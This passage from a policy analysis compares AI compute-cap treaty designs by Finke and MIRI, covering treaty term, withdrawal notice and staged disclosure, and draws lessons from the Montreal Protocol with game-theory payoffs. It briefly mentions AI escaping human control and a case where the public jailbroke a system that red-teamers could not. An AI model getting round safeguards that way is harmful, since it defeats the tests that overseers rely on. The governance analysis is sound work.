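| START I, 1991 | 15 years, renewable for 5 | 6 months |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, renewable for up to 5 | 3 months |
| MIRI draft on AI, 2025 | Unlimited | 12 months |
| Finke's proposal for AI, 2026 | 5 years, renewable for 2 | 4 months |

Finke recommends a five-year cap on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions under which governments may raise the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

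A short term gives negotiators less to fight over. Suppose one version of a treaty is worth 1 a year more to a country than another, and the country discounts the future at 2% a year. The better version is worth an extra 50 if the treaty lasts forever, but only about 4.8 if it lasts five years. If the country loses 5 for each year without a treaty, holding out even one year for the better five-year version would leave it worse off. This is why states in Fearon's model settle short-lived deals sooner. The effect is weaker if everyone expects the first terms to become the starting point for renewal, because the winner would then keep part of the advantage.

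The drawback is that everyone knows when the limits may end. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last part of the term preparing to race. The treaty might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Its navy was already planning the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice that size, and began building it within a year of the treaty's end.

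An end date also weakens the punishment for cheating. In the first example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cheater gained 1 a year until the other side noticed, then lost 2 a year. In the last year of a treaty, a cheater has no later years in which to lose 2, so it gains by cheating. Both sides can foresee this, which makes the year before less secure too.

A good chance of renewal can restore the incentive to comply in a treaty's last year. Suppose renewal would bring two more years in which both sides comply, worth 4 to each side. A party that thought renewal at least 25% likely would then do better to comply in the last year. This works only if the parties expect the renewed treaty to hold.

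What happens by default when the term ends determines which side has to persuade the other. Under Finke's proposal, the cap lapses unless the parties agree to extend it, so the government most eager to race can end it by refusing an extension. Under the MIRI draft, the more cautious of the two powers can use its veto to keep the limits in place. An American president who feared a permanent halt would probably prefer Finke's version, while someone who expected the next generation of models to be deadly would prefer MIRI's.

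Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A country that never signed could obtain enough chips to match the cap and start building a data centre, and members need to be free to leave before it can overtake them. The notice period would have to be shorter if builders became faster, and could be longer if members could detect or prevent such projects. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

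Members who stay, by contrast, want longer notice because it gives them more time to respond. Four months would probably be enough if the departing member acted honestly. Even the slower countries in Gan's examples need only two months to restart development, so they could be ready by the day the limits stopped binding. A government that wanted a head start would be more likely to cheat in secret than to announce its departure.

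Nobody has yet found a satisfactory condition for lifting the limits. The condition should reflect the real danger, but governments also have to be able to check it, and companies that want to resume will look for the easiest way to satisfy it. Finke describes a case in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that treated the first result as proof of safety would have lifted its limits too early.

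A period without AI accidents is easier to verify, but it is weak evidence about the stronger models that the treaty forbids. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also deliberately cause an accident. A council of experts could weigh more kinds of evidence, though governments might resent letting it decide. Finke proposes letting an organisation study the question while the cap is in force. That is a good reason to sign before the conditions are ready, provided the parties can accept that the cap may lapse before they are.

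### Beginning with disclosure

Governments that doubt the inspection tools, or lack domestic support for strict limits, could start with a more limited agreement. Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China might build up to the MIRI draft in stages, though they present this as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What the two governments do | What they gain at once |
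|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renounce first use of AI cyberattacks on services such as power grids and hospitals. Begin tracking chips and developing inspection tools | Less risk of a sudden attack, and a better picture of their own chips |
| 2 | Open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems, and announce the largest training runs in advance | Fewer false alarms about the other side's progress |
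| 3 | Negotiate the limits and try out ways to verify how chips are used | Evidence of what inspections can detect and what secrets they expose |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into force | Protection against each other's large training runs |

In the last two stages, researchers would use the pause to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment, and the world would then develop superintelligence with safeguards. The tools in the first stage closely resemble those that AI company employees asked for in July 2026, and would be useful even if the two governments never went further.

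Smaller steps also limit how much each side can lose to a cheater. Suppose full disclosure sets each government back 5 units and benefits the other by 8. If they exchange everything at once, a government that sends false information avoids the loss of 5. If they split the exchange into five equal steps, lying in the first step avoids a loss of only 1. If the other side finds out before the second step and stops, the liar misses the remaining four steps, which would have brought a net gain of 0.6 each, or 2.4 in total. Honesty is therefore the better choice at the start. In the last step, lying still avoids a loss of 1 and there are no later steps to miss, so the parties need to expect some further benefit from cooperating.

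The second stage is harder to divide, because each government would reveal the location and size of its data centres and could not take that information back if the talks failed. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan in 1946 for the same reason. Negotiators could start with privately owned sites that satellites can already see, and leave military ones for later.

Chips are easier to regulate in stages. MIRI's plan would register the largest clusters first, because they could exceed the cap on training compute soonest. Governments would register clusters of 1,000 H100s by day 10 and clusters of 100 H100s by day 100, before either could finish a forbidden training run.

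The main danger is that the two governments complete the easy stages and stop there. By December 2026 they had promised a channel for reporting incidents, which resembles part of the second stage, but had not begun to negotiate limits. The first two stages require neither side to give up any capability, so completing them is little evidence of whether the governments would accept the fourth. These stages also take time, so dangerous models could arrive when the governments have good communications but no limits. The governments could guard against this by setting a date for the third stage when they sign the first, provided they keep to it.

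### Promises that depend on others joining

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of them, had ratified it. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*) use a formal model to explain why countries that could leave the work to others still agree to bind themselves with such a threshold.

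Suppose five countries are considering a limit on AI development. Each country that adopts the limit loses 4, but its doing so is worth 2 to every country, including itself. A country that adopts the limit alone gets 2 − 4 = −2, while if all five adopt it, each gets 10 − 4 = 6.

If the limit instead binds only when all five sign, a country that signs first gets 0 until the others follow, the same as if it had not signed. If the other four have signed, its own signature raises its payoff from 0 to 6. Signing can never leave it worse off, so it has no reason to fear moving first.

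A threshold of three is easier to reach but creates a different problem. The table's last column adds a trade penalty of 3 for countries that stay out once the treaty is in force.

| Other countries that have signed | Payoff from signing | Payoff from staying out | Staying out with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Without the penalty, only three countries join the treaty. They get 2 each, while the two countries outside get 6 each, so every country would like the others to join first. The penalty makes joining the better choice for the fourth and fifth countries too.

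A treaty that takes effect only when enough countries sign it can still stall over its terms. Suppose one version keeps the American controls on chip exports and is worth 10 to the United States and 2 to China. Another lifts the controls and is worth 2 to the United States and 10 to China. The other three countries get 6 from either version. If each version requires all five signatures, the United States can safely sign only the first and China only the second, in which case neither takes effect and everyone gets 0. The signature requirement may even make holding out easier, because each government can truthfully tell its public that it has signed a treaty.

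A threshold also doesn't stop a country from signing and then cheating. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* makes the same point about promises to match other countries' efforts, which are "cheap talk" if anyone can go back on them.

Conditional offers have often failed in practice. In 1992, the European Community proposed a carbon tax on condition that other rich countries adopted it too, according to the economist Barrett (2008) in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. The other countries refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the Europeans offered to cut emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same, but eventually agreed to 8%. Kyoto also needed a minimum number of ratifications to take effect, and Barrett finds that this requirement did little to change countries' behavior.

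### Why Montreal worked, and how AI differs

Barrett credits much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its other rules. Members could not trade in CFCs, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The threat of this ban was enough, so members never had to use it. The threat was credible because trading with outsiders would have let production move to countries without limits. Poorer countries had more time to comply and had their costs paid by rich countries through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. India at first refused to join. It joined in 1992, as its export market shrank and members promised it payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

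The treaty's first limits were also modest. The 1987 text required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs, and three years later members agreed to phase them out. By 1998 they had amended or adjusted the treaty seven times. DeSombre notes that the negotiations began while countries were still unsure how much damage the gases did and how much acting would cost. They did not need to settle those questions first, because they could change the limits later.

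Barrett acknowledges that the conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing the gases was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to sell the substitutes. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the expected benefits were large enough for some influential states to act alone.

A company that stops training stronger AI models has no such substitute to sell, and its government may lose a lead over a rival. Scientists also disagree much more about the danger from AI than they did about the danger from ozone loss. These differences matter more than the details of the ozone treaty, because they determine how large the rewards and penalties in an AI agreement would have to be.

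The trade ban is the easiest part of the Montreal Protocol to copy, at least when it is aimed at smaller countries. The MIRI draft would similarly restrict sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which could do little frontier training without them. The threat would work less well on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States already controls the most advanced chips, and it has used much of its leverage over China by restricting their sale without a treaty. It could offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for safety commitments, a bargain known as "chips for safety". But Montreal's fund could stop paying a country that broke its promises, while Washington could not take back chips it had already sold. It could withdraw the benefit only if it rented out computing power instead.

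Wide membership is also worth less in an AI agreement than in a climate agreement. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2018) models a system like the Paris climate agreement, in which each country chooses its own pledge. The pledges are weaker than those in a jointly negotiated treaty, but more countries join, so the total effort can be larger. That helps with emissions because each country's cuts add to the total. With AI, one developer that trains a dangerous model could undo the restraint of all the others, so weak pledges from a hundred countries would not replace firm ones from the United States and China.

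The Montreal Protocol's method of tightening limits over time suits AI better, because algorithms keep improving, but it conflicts with Finke's advice to set a short term. Barrett considers five-year targets "entirely unsuited" to lasting change and praises Montreal for making its cuts permanent. He reasons partly that coal plants last for 40 or 50 years, and this point applies less to AI chips. But a permanent treaty would also keep parties from racing to prepare for an end date.

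A modest cap with no end date that members could later tighten would combine some of these advantages. It would be easier to negotiate at first than MIRI's full limits, though each side would expect tighter limits to follow and would want control over the next step. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on gases it already covers by a two-thirds majority, which binds the rest without each having to ratify the change. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept being outvoted on AI. If both kept a veto, either could block a tighter cap while better algorithms made the existing one weaker every year.
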